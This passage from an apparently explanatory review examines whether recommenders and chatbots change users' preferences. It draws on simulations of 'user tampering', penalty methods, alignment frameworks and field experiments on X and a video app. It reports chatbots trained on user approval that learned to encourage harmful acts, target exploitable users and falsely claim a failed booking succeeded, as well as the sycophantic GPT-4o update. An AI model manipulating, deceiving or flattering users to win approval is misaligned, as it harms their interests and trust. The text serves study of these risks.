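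The political and investment experiments used different scales, so only the relative gains are comparable. Tailoring increased movement towards the AI's view by about half in the investment experiment and by about 5 percent in the political ones. The investment experiment was smaller and much less precise, which may explain some of the gap. The tasks also differed. Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose investments with no obvious favourite, and nudges probably work best when people have no firm preference. A person's job and income may also matter more to their investments than to their view of a topic like electoral reform. The larger experiments are the better guide to political persuasion, and they suggest that a profile helps a little.

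### Does noticing the influence help?

There is little evidence that knowing about personalised influence helps people resist it. The investors noticed the tailoring and still changed their rankings. Rahman and colleagues also cite a later study by Matz and colleagues, in which telling people that an AI model had written a message to suit their personality did not eliminate the message's effect.

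AI writing assistants also seem able to influence their users without having much information about them. In research by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues describe, a biased assistant shifted its users' attitudes, and warning people about the bias did not prevent this. The finding concerns the assistant's bias and not personalisation.

Writing with such an assistant may also resemble the choice-blindness experiments, in which people adopted opinions they wrongly believed they had already expressed. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence may come to treat it as their own view. The comparison is limited because participants in those experiments did not know anyone had altered their answers, while users of an assistant can see which words it suggests.

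### Do personalised effects last?

Most of these studies tracked effects for only minutes. Rahman and colleagues measured the second ranking immediately after the conversation, and only two of the recommender studies that Jesse and Jannach reviewed looked at long-term effects. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained after a month. This is a substantial share for a conversation that typically lasted about nine minutes, but it is weak evidence about personalisation, which accounted for so little of the initial effect.

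*Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed a personalised intervention for four weeks. Every day, participants did as many crunches as they could and held a wall-sit (a squat with the back against a wall) for as long as possible. Before each exercise, participants in one group watched a video of a fitter person doing it, with their own face swapped onto the person's body. The control group received instructions but no videos.

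The video group improved faster at first, but its progress slowed after about two weeks, and by the final week the two groups were improving at roughly the same pace. The video group was still ahead. Its total improvement by then, as a percentage of each person's first-day performance, was 31 points larger than the control group's for wall-sits and 28 points larger for crunches. The video group's enjoyment and sense of competence peaked in the first week, then fell back towards the control group's level.

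He and colleagues conclude that people got used to the videos but adopted the fitter version of themselves as a personal goal. If so, the videos changed something close to a preference. But the study was small, starting with 31 people and ending with 15. It also cannot show that the participant's own face made the difference, because nobody in the control group watched the same videos with a stranger's face.

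A simpler explanation for the lasting lead is that people who train harder for two weeks have stronger muscles in the fourth, even if their motivation has returned to normal. The videos also continued until the end of the study. To find out whether participants had adopted a new goal, researchers would have to stop the videos and the payments, then see who kept exercising.

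## Why might an algorithm change preferences without being told to?

The savings app that sends Rory messages learns which message is most likely to work next time. Its score counts only the next response, so changing what Rory values would not raise it. Suppose the app instead counts every deposit Rory makes over the coming year. If some sequence of messages turns Rory into a person who responds more often, that sequence will produce a higher total, and a good enough learning algorithm may find it. The algorithm can do this without any concept of a preference, using only a record of which sequences led to high totals.

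### The next click or the next thousand

In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions lead to high rewards. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes how engineers apply it to feeds. The state is the system's record of the user, such as recent clicks on each type of article. The action is the article or list of articles the system shows next. The reward is a number calculated from the user's response, such as 1 for a click and 0 for none. Training adjusts the policy, which is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state, to increase the total reward. A short-sighted ("myopic") system counts only the reward from the next action, while a long-horizon system adds up the rewards from many actions.

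Suppose a user clicks on 60 percent of type A videos and 20 percent of type B videos. After five rounds of type B videos, the user acquires a taste for them and clicks on 90 percent of them. The table shows the expected number of clicks.

| Rounds counted | Always showing A | Always showing B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 12 | 14.5 |

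A system that plans five rounds ahead will show A, and one that plans 20 rounds ahead will show B. Shifting the user yields more total clicks from round 12 on, once the extra clicks have made up for the five poor rounds at the start. Many systems have no fixed end point and instead weight each round at a constant fraction *γ* of the one before. They will show B if 0.2(1 − *γ*⁵) + 0.9*γ*⁵ is greater than 0.6, which happens when *γ* is above about 0.89.

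Judged by the user's original tastes, 20 rounds of B are worth only 20 × 0.2 = 4 clicks, compared with 12 for A. The system gains 2.5 clicks by showing a feed that the user would once have found a third as good. (The example treats clicks as a measure of liking, which real clicks only roughly are.)

Companies have good reasons to optimise for more than the next click. *RecoMind* (2025), which describes a method for moving very large platforms to reinforcement learning, points out that training on immediate responses can make feeds repetitive and narrow. Its method optimises a whole session, meaning an unbroken series of interactions. A system that does this still has much less room to benefit from a change in taste than one that counts months of use.

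### Incentive, ability and effect

The example shows an incentive, in the sense that shifting the user would raise the score. Whether a real system could find this strategy and whether any real user would change in this way are separate questions that each need their own evidence.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the concern in 2019, and Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied it in experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They start from a recommender that engineers judge by how well it predicts clicks, which can improve by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the score, revealed if the learning method would produce that behaviour given enough training, and pursued if the trained system does it.

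A test by Krueger and colleagues shows how a system can pursue long-term rewards even if its designers meant it to consider only immediate ones. A learner plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its reward in the next round by a full point. A learner that counts only the present reward should never cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost never did. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. Many learners now cooperated, apparently because those that happened to cooperate scored better later and were copied more often. Companies do something similar when they run several versions of a feed for weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. This kind of selection could favour versions that change users' preferences, even if each version is designed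 to maximise only the next click.

The same researchers built a toy news site. They assumed that seeing an article always increases a reader's interest in its topic, and that readers use the site more when they find the top article more interesting. When they added the copying procedure, the recommender's predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, usually until only one type was left. This matters for interpreting real data, because an audience's average taste can shift when some people leave, even if nobody's own taste has changed.

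Kasirzadeh and Evans extended the argument to reinforcement learning, which platforms were starting to adopt. A recommendation can affect a user's interests, the interests affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the reward. The designer cannot simply block this path, because a system that ignores how people responded to earlier recommendations cannot learn what to recommend. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a recommender exploits this path. Their test is whether the learned policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect users' preferences.

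In one simulation, a recommender offers 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Simulated users who see articles from the opposing side become more likely to click on articles from their own. With a left-wing user, the trained recommender spends roughly the first quarter of the session testing left-wing and centrist articles. It then shows mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicks on but which push the user further left. In the second half, it shows left-wing articles, which the user is now more likely to click on. It does the reverse with right-wing users, but does not use this strategy on centrists, whose preferences it cannot shift.

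Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple rule that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with the most successful source. It earned similar rewards, which means that polarising users brought little extra benefit. Repeated training runs still arrived at the polarising policy, so a small incentive can be enough if the algorithm is good at finding it.

This simulation shows that an algorithm can change simulated users whose reactions the researchers had chosen in advance. They based those reactions on a real study of polarisation but greatly simplified them. They also use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and each simulated user is just three click probabilities, so the result doesn't show which of these things a real recommender would change.

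The simulated readers are also unusually passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who adjust how much recommended content they consume. It finds conditions under which this leaves them better off in both the short and long term, even though they consume less. If real users behave like this, a system gains less from shifting their preferences, because it loses clicks when it pushes too hard.

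Another difficulty in observing preference change on a real service is that a temporary change to a feed can have lasting effects without changing the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment, explains how this happens. Like the savings app, a recommender gets little data about what it rarely shows. A temporary campaign for a neglected category generates new data, the system updates its estimate of the user's interest, and the feed stays different after the campaign ends. In the example with A and B, a lasting rise in clicks on B could mean that the user has changed, or that the system now has a better estimate of what the user already liked.

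### Safe shifts and a penalty

If long-horizon systems have an incentive to shift preferences, one response is to predict the shift before release and penalize the system for it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*.

In this model, a user's preferences are a vector, a list of numbers measuring how much the user values each feature of an item. The value of an item is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the matching preference. If a user's preferences for comedy and politics are (3, 1), a clip with features (0.5, 2) is worth 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3.5. If the preferences shift to (1, 3), the same clip is worth 6.5.

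Nobody can observe these numbers directly, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on past records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences, and a fixed rule converts the estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training improves the estimates until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it pick a list. They then simulate the user's choice, add that choice to the history and repeat. This forecasts how preferences would change under a system that no real person has used.

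Choices alone do not reveal preferences, so the researchers had to specify in advance the rule that links the two. They found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate when this rule was somewhat wrong.

To decide which preference shifts are acceptable, Carroll and colleagues name a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful and treat large departures from them as suspicious. They do not try to define good changes. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. Another is how preferences would develop if the user saw randomly selected items, which stands in for having no recommender.

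The penalty is the difference between how much users value the chosen items under the preferences the system has induced and how much they would value them under the baseline preferences. In the example with A and B, 20 rounds of B are worth 14.5 under the induced preferences and 4 under the original ones, so the penalty is 10.5. If the designer subtracts this penalty with weight *w*, B scores 14.5 − 10.5*w* and A still scores 12. Any *w* above about 0.24 makes A the better choice.

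Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences followed an adapted version of the model of chosen preferences. They deliberately made users more predictable in some regions of the preference space, so that moving them there would increase engagement. The table shows the total value of the items users chose, judged by different preferences.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-horizon, with penalty |
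|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender achieved the most engagement, but with items to which users would originally have given a slightly negative value. The short-sighted recommender, which ignored later clicks, moved users' preferences in the same direction but less far, because the items that did best at each moment also happened to change preferences a little. Shortening the horizon can therefore remove the incentive to change users' preferences, but those preferences may still change.

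The penalty worked well for the long-horizon system, but it reduced engagement by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28. The paper describes this loss as slight, though a company that depends on advertising would probably not consider it so.

The forecasts were also too optimistic about the riskier system. Carroll and colleagues add up the three measures in the table to get each recommender's overall score. When they used the learned model of users for both training and evaluation, the unpenalised long-horizon recommender's estimated score was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. The penalised version's estimated score was still higher, which is enough to choose between the two but not to decide whether either is safe.

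The penalty also misses some preference changes, because it compares values only for items that users chose. If a video feed leads someone to lose interest in books, the penalty does not include that loss, since the feed never offers books.

### Is the baseline neutral?

The size of the penalty depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the user in the example would have discovered B on their own after ten rounds. Under that baseline, 20 rounds of B are worth 10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.9 = 11, and the gap shrinks from 10.5 to 3.5. The system now looks much less intrusive, even though its behavior is the same.

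Neither of the proposed baselines is neutral. If initial preferences are the baseline, every change looks suspicious, including changes people would welcome, such as learning to enjoy difficult music. Those initial preferences may also be the product of years of earlier recommendations. To address this, Carroll and colleagues propose estimating what a user's preferences were before the recorded interactions began, but no model can recover influences that left no trace in the data.

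Random recommendations are a strange substitute for everyday life, in which people find things through friends, libraries and their own searches. A random selection also depends on what the platform has in stock. If most of its videos are angry political commentary, most of the recommendations in the "natural" baseline will be too. And a natural change isn't always good, since people can develop a gambling habit without software.

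Carroll and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the baselines as preliminary. The comparison is most useful for flagging large gaps that a company should investigate, but someone still has to decide whether the change is bad.

### Which preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) take up that decision in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a single reward function assigns a number to each step, and the system tries to maximise the total. Their framework, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has a family of reward functions *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where *θ* is the person's current state of mind. The system's actions can change *θ* as well as the outside world. A state of mind includes beliefs and emotions, so the framework covers more than preference change.

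In the main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. The first exposure is worth −100 under his original preferences, and each later one is worth 100 under his new ones. Over three rounds, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that scores each round by Bob's preferences at the time will convert him whenever it looks more than two rounds ahead.

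Most people would say that Bob's original view should count. But the same numbers could describe a child who hates piano practice and grows to love it, and many parents would then favour the later view. The numbers alone therefore don't determine which view should count. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every view the person could come to hold.

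They then compare eight ways of defining what the system should maximise, which they call notions of alignment.

| Notion | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards shifting people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to everything before | Ignores earlier objections, so it rewards winning people over by any means |
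| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock people into old views, and can still change them |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural development, and can still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but only if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits little except doing nothing |
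| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Limits what the system can do, and still permits influence that pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | One that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Under ParetoUD, a policy passes if it is at least as good as the system doing nothing, judged by every view the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one that cannot be made better by one view's standards without becoming worse by another's. This allows influence that all the person's possible selves would approve of. Bob's two possible selves disagree completely, so the system has to do nothing.

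A system can change a person's initial preferences even while serving them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it follows his original wishes.

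Current systems often resemble one of these notions even though no one chose it. A recommender that learns from clicks over a long horizon uses something close to real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's view at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading an answer is closer to final reward. In the example with A and B, final reward favours the shift even more strongly than real-time reward does, because it counts all 20 rounds of B at the new rate of 90 percent. This gives B a total of 18, compared with 12 for A.

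Changing the horizon does not solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases with one irreversible change, a system using real-time reward will have an incentive to cause the change if the average reward is higher afterwards and the system looks far enough ahead. But a system with a short horizon can miss the harm its influence does later. Clickbait gets the next click but makes people trust the feed less, and only a system that looks further ahead takes the lost trust into account. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. The right horizon therefore depends on the kind of influence the designer is worried about.

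Carroll and colleagues show that each of the eight notions fails in at least one invented case, but this doesn't mean it usually fails. A tutoring system might do well with a privileged reward, for example, since students, parents and teachers broadly agree that learning algebra is good. The comparison does show that a formula cannot replace judgement about which changes are acceptable. The framework also has no direct way to express meta-preferences, which might settle some of the disagreements between a person's earlier and later selves.

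Later work has mostly accepted this conclusion and built on it. *Constructive Alignment* argues that ParetoUD becomes trivial unless designers add some standard for evaluating changes, and that influence over preferences is unavoidable and not inherently bad. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations rather than single users. It points out that personalised assistants usually aim at the preferences they have currently inferred, so they don't allow for changes in the user or in society.

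### Training on users' approval

Chatbots raise the same issue when companies train them on users' reactions. A thumbs-up takes the place of a click. A feed has to choose from existing items, but a chatbot can write whatever is most likely to get a thumbs-up.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took small language models that had already gone through safety training and trained them further on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one scenario, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approves of replies that encourage it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage the user. When only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded this behaviour, it learned to recognise those users and still gave the others appropriate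 advice.

In another scenario, a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used a separate model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead. The manipulative models often scored no differently from the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

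This is good evidence of ability, though no real people took part. It is not evidence of preference change, even within the simulation. The false booking works by changing a belief, and the therapist supports a wish that the user already has. In a third scenario, the chatbot leaves out the risks of a harmful action so that more users take it, which changes their behaviour. The training rewarded ratings over only one or two turns, and changing what someone values usually takes longer than telling them what they want to hear. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten turns, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. That may have more to do with the method being weak than with long horizons being safe.

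*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results from real users of Meta's chatbot, who can mark a reply with a heart. The researchers, who worked at Meta, trained a model to predict which replies would receive hearts, then used its predictions as one of three rewards for the chatbot, along with helpfulness and safety. In a randomised test, a version trained with a small weight on predicted hearts received 9.7 percent more hearts than a version trained without them, and a version with three times that weight received 28 percent more.

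The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. When the researchers pushed the training too far, it ended conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which people tend to reward with a heart. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell as the weight on hearts rose. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart initially, so the 28 percent increase amounts to roughly three extra hearts per 10,000 messages.

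Because Han and colleagues assigned people to the versions at random, we can tell that the training caused the extra hearts. But it could have done so without changing anyone's preferences, because people who have always liked a warm goodbye will give more hearts to a chatbot that says goodbye warmly more often. As with the fixed feed, Meta could test for a change in preferences by giving everyone the same plain version after a few months. It could then check whether former users of the bubbly version still rated plain replies lower than other users did, once they had time to readjust.

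The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

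Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but randomised tests suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI went ahead because of those results. The episode is strong evidence that training partly on approval can produce a model that seeks users' approval against their interests, although OpenAI made several changes together, so it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed. It is not evidence that the model changed what people wanted, because the tests measured ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, which would all rise if the model simply gave people more of what they already enjoyed.

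In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with replies that please people at first and disappoint them later, as a longer horizon does with clickbait. But it would not discourage replies that make people easier to please, because a user who had come to want flattery would report being satisfied as long as the flattery continued.

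## Have feeds and recommendations changed what people want?

A recommender that optimizes over a long enough period can get better results by changing its users' preferences, and in simulations recommenders learn to do this. To find out whether feeds have changed what real people want, researchers need to vary the feed at random and measure more than clicks. Few experiments do both, and the most informative one is about political opinions.

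### Turning a feed on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, while the algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's involvement. They randomly assigned active users in the United States to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

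Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so their answers show the effect of turning the algorithm on. The rest had been using the algorithmic feed, so their answers show the effect of turning it off. The table gives these effects in standard deviations. For political attitudes, positive numbers mean a more conservative position.

| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning the algorithm off |
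|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All political attitudes combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the one in the last row, which combines loyalty to a party with dislike of the other one. For example, 25.2 percent of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed called the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of them, and the estimate for political attitudes is precise enough to rule out a shift back of the same size.

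The likely reason is that the algorithm changed which accounts people followed. News organisations made up 11 percent of the posts it showed, compared with 27 percent in the chronological feed, and it showed more posts from political activists and conservatives. People who switched to it began following more conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds would then have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched, so turning the algorithm off would not bring back their original feed.

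This may also explain an earlier null result. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation over periods of up to three months.

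Switching users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one only reveals effects of the algorithm that fade before the experiment ends. Suppose an algorithm moves users' opinions from 40 to 50 on a 100-point scale during their first year on a platform, partly by leading them to follow new accounts. Researchers then switch half of these users to a chronological feed. If everyone keeps following the same accounts, both halves stay at 50 and the measured effect is zero. It would also be zero if the new opinions no longer depended on the feed, or if the algorithm had never influenced anyone.

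Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether fit this explanation, because leaving also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation.

The explanation is still partly an inference, because nobody randomly assigned the long-standing algorithm users to their first exposure. People on the chronological feed had chosen it. On average, they were older and better educated than those on the algorithmic feed, and they used X more for news. The effects of turning the algorithm on and off still differed after adjusting for such characteristics, but the groups may also differ in ways the survey missed, such as how much they like to control what they see.

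### Changed opinions or changed reading?

The experiment clearly changed the information people saw, and it probably changed their beliefs too. Whether prosecutors are trying to stop a candidate's campaign is largely a question of fact, and people who read more activists and fewer news reports will answer it differently.

Policy priorities are closer to preferences, but they also depend on beliefs. Someone who reads about crime every day may rank it higher because they think it has become more common, even if they care about safety no more than before. Party loyalty, probably the most deeply held of the attitudes measured, did not change, though seven weeks may have been too short to change it.

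The participants were also still using their assigned feeds when they answered the final survey. To find out whether their evaluations had changed, researchers would have to give both groups the same feed and the same facts for a while, then survey them again. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If they do, the algorithm may mostly have helped people find accounts they were already inclined to agree with.

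Studies of YouTube raised a similar doubt. They found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step.

Outside politics, there is more direct evidence that recommendations work through beliefs. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) reports a field experiment that randomised which films a service recommended and asked users what they believed about the films. It concludes that recommendations influence what people watch in large part by giving them information, which may leave their taste in films unchanged.

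### A campaign for sleep that kept people awake

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps asked 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers to go to bed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Luo, Yao and Zhang, describes the experiment built into this campaign. For about a week, the app gave these videos a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most about one in 400 videos in a typical day's feed.

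The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. In a sample of 200,000 people, those in the boosted group spent 14.75 percent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18 percent more time overall. Only 18 percent of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group, so the effect on people who received one must have been much larger. The researchers estimate their late-night use nearly doubled. In the whole boosted group, total use stayed almost 1 percent higher for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher in the eighth week.

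Luo, Yao and Zhang argue that the app had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, and that the campaign supplied the missing data. In their model, the quality of the match between a user and a feed is

1 − (*θ* − *λ*)².

Here *θ* is the user's taste for a category and *λ* is how much of it the feed contains, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If *θ* is 0.9 and the app wrongly sets *λ* at 0.5, the match is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If the app learns from the campaign and raises *λ* to 0.85, the match improves to 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, and the user watches more.

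Because the model treats tastes (*θ*) as fixed, it can explain how a campaign could reveal a taste, but not how the campaign or the new feed could create one. The choice between these explanations has to be based on the data.

### Did the app discover a taste or create one?

The best argument for discovery is that one video of less than 30 seconds is unlikely to give anyone a new taste. After the campaign, the app's recommendations also changed in a way that suggests learning, with more videos from categories that celebrity fans already tended to receive, such as games and anime, and fewer about cars and books. Time spent on live streams, which the boosted ranking did not affect, stayed the same. That counts against the idea that the celebrities made people fonder of the whole app.

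Other results fit the discovery account less well. If the app had found a hidden taste for celebrity videos, their share of the feed should have grown most. In the eight weeks after the campaign, it grew only 0.6 percent, from about 2.03 to 2.04 percent of recommended videos, while the share of games grew 3.9 percent and anime 2.5 percent.

The time of day might explain this. The app ranks videos partly by the hour, so people who stay up later may receive more of whatever it tends to show at night. If that includes games and anime, the mix would shift even if the app's estimates of their tastes had not changed. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help rule this out.

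The researchers also expected the app to learn most about users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, since it could already predict what the others liked. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

There is also some evidence that the users changed. In almost every category, they became more likely to watch the videos the app recommended. Luo, Yao and Zhang attribute this to the app choosing better videos within each category, such as better football videos for a football fan. But the same thing would happen if people had come to enjoy the videos more, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully rule out that users became more attached to the app.

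A habit of staying up late is probably a more plausible alternative explanation to discovery than a new taste for celebrities. The researchers reject habit because it should lead people to repeat their old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of categories they watched changed. But a habit of opening the app at 2 a.m. could also change the mix, for the reason just given. Such a habit would also fit the slow decline in extra late-night use, from 6.9 percent in the first week after the campaign to 3.6 percent in the eighth.

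Discovery therefore remains the better explanation of how people first responded to the reminder, but it is a less certain explanation of the following two months. The app might also have done both in turn, first discovering a mild interest and then strengthening it by showing more of the same.

Researchers could separate them with the fixed-feed test described earlier. A month after the campaign, the boosted group and the control group would receive the same videos at the same hour. If the boosted group still watched more, the users themselves would have changed. Running the test before the campaign as well would show whether the people who responded already liked celebrity videos.

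The study measured how long people watched, not whether they were better off.

### Ratings that drift towards the prediction

A recommender can also influence how much people say they liked something, which is a problem for researchers who use ratings instead of viewing time. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In two of them, people saw a system's predicted rating for a television programme, watched the programme and rated it immediately afterwards. Their ratings moved towards the prediction, and the more the researchers had raised or lowered it, the further the ratings moved. The effect depended on how reliable the system seemed, so people were not simply copying the last number they had seen.

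The paper interprets this as a change in a constructed preference, but part of it may be a change in how people use the rating scale. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, found that graphical displays of the predicted rating shifted people's own ratings less than numerical displays did, though no display removed the bias completely. The bias arose partly because the prediction and the viewer's answer used compatible scales. If the prediction had only changed how much viewers enjoyed the programme, its format should have mattered less.

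Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues note in *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences* that earlier research found effects on people's economic behaviour as well as their ratings. This makes the shifts harder to dismiss as careless answers, although people might pay more for a product because they take a high predicted rating as evidence of its quality. The laboratory results also provide little evidence about whether someone would still like the programme more a month later.

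Such shifts can also mislead the recommender. Suppose a viewer would have given a film three stars, but the service predicts four and the viewer then gives it three and a half. The system will record an error of half a star instead of a full star, and may keep overestimating how much the viewer likes similar films. An apparent shift in taste towards the recommendations may therefore be partly a measurement error that the recommendations caused.

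Researchers can reduce the problem by asking people what they like before showing them a prediction. According to *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), people predict their own ratings of films they haven't seen better than recommender systems do. This suggests that people know things about their tastes that their recorded behaviour does not reveal, so a feed may plausibly improve by discovering tastes they already had. Ratings are also noisy, as in the free-choice experiments, so a difference between two ratings by the same person is weak evidence that their taste has changed.

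### What people respond to and what they say they want

Feeds mostly learn from engagement, and engagement can differ from what people say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured this gap with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets from the algorithmic feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.

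Overall, people liked the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm chose tweets that were angrier and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and these left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed.

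*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in late 2024. The researchers asked 715 American users about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that people followed broadly matched their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the algorithm tended to promote the ones that matched less well (a correlation of −0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

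Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts they disagreed with. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so replying to such posts may lead X to show people more of them. Epstein and colleagues present this only as a possible mechanism, since their data on individual behaviour cover just 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

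These studies show that a rise in engagement is poor evidence of a new preference, because people respond to things they do not want to see. They also suggest that feeds have not simply led people to want whatever the algorithm selects. If years of engagement ranking had done that, the gap between what people see and what they say they want should have closed. The evidence for this is weak, because each study measured the gap at only one point in time, and it may once have been wider.

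People's stated preferences are not a neutral standard either. When Milli and colleagues ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included more civil posts from opponents.

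### Do recommendations narrow what people consume?

A feed might also change preferences by repeatedly showing people what they already like, until they lose interest in everything else. The field evidence on this narrowing is mixed. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes research on the Chinese shopping sites JD and Taobao in which personalised recommendations reinforced shoppers' existing preferences and made them less likely to pick the products experts considered best. However, the research compared people with and without personal accounts, who may shop differently anyway. Other studies, including a field experiment on Spotify, found that recommendations made individual listening less varied, while some research on online shops found that people explored more but converged on the same popular products.

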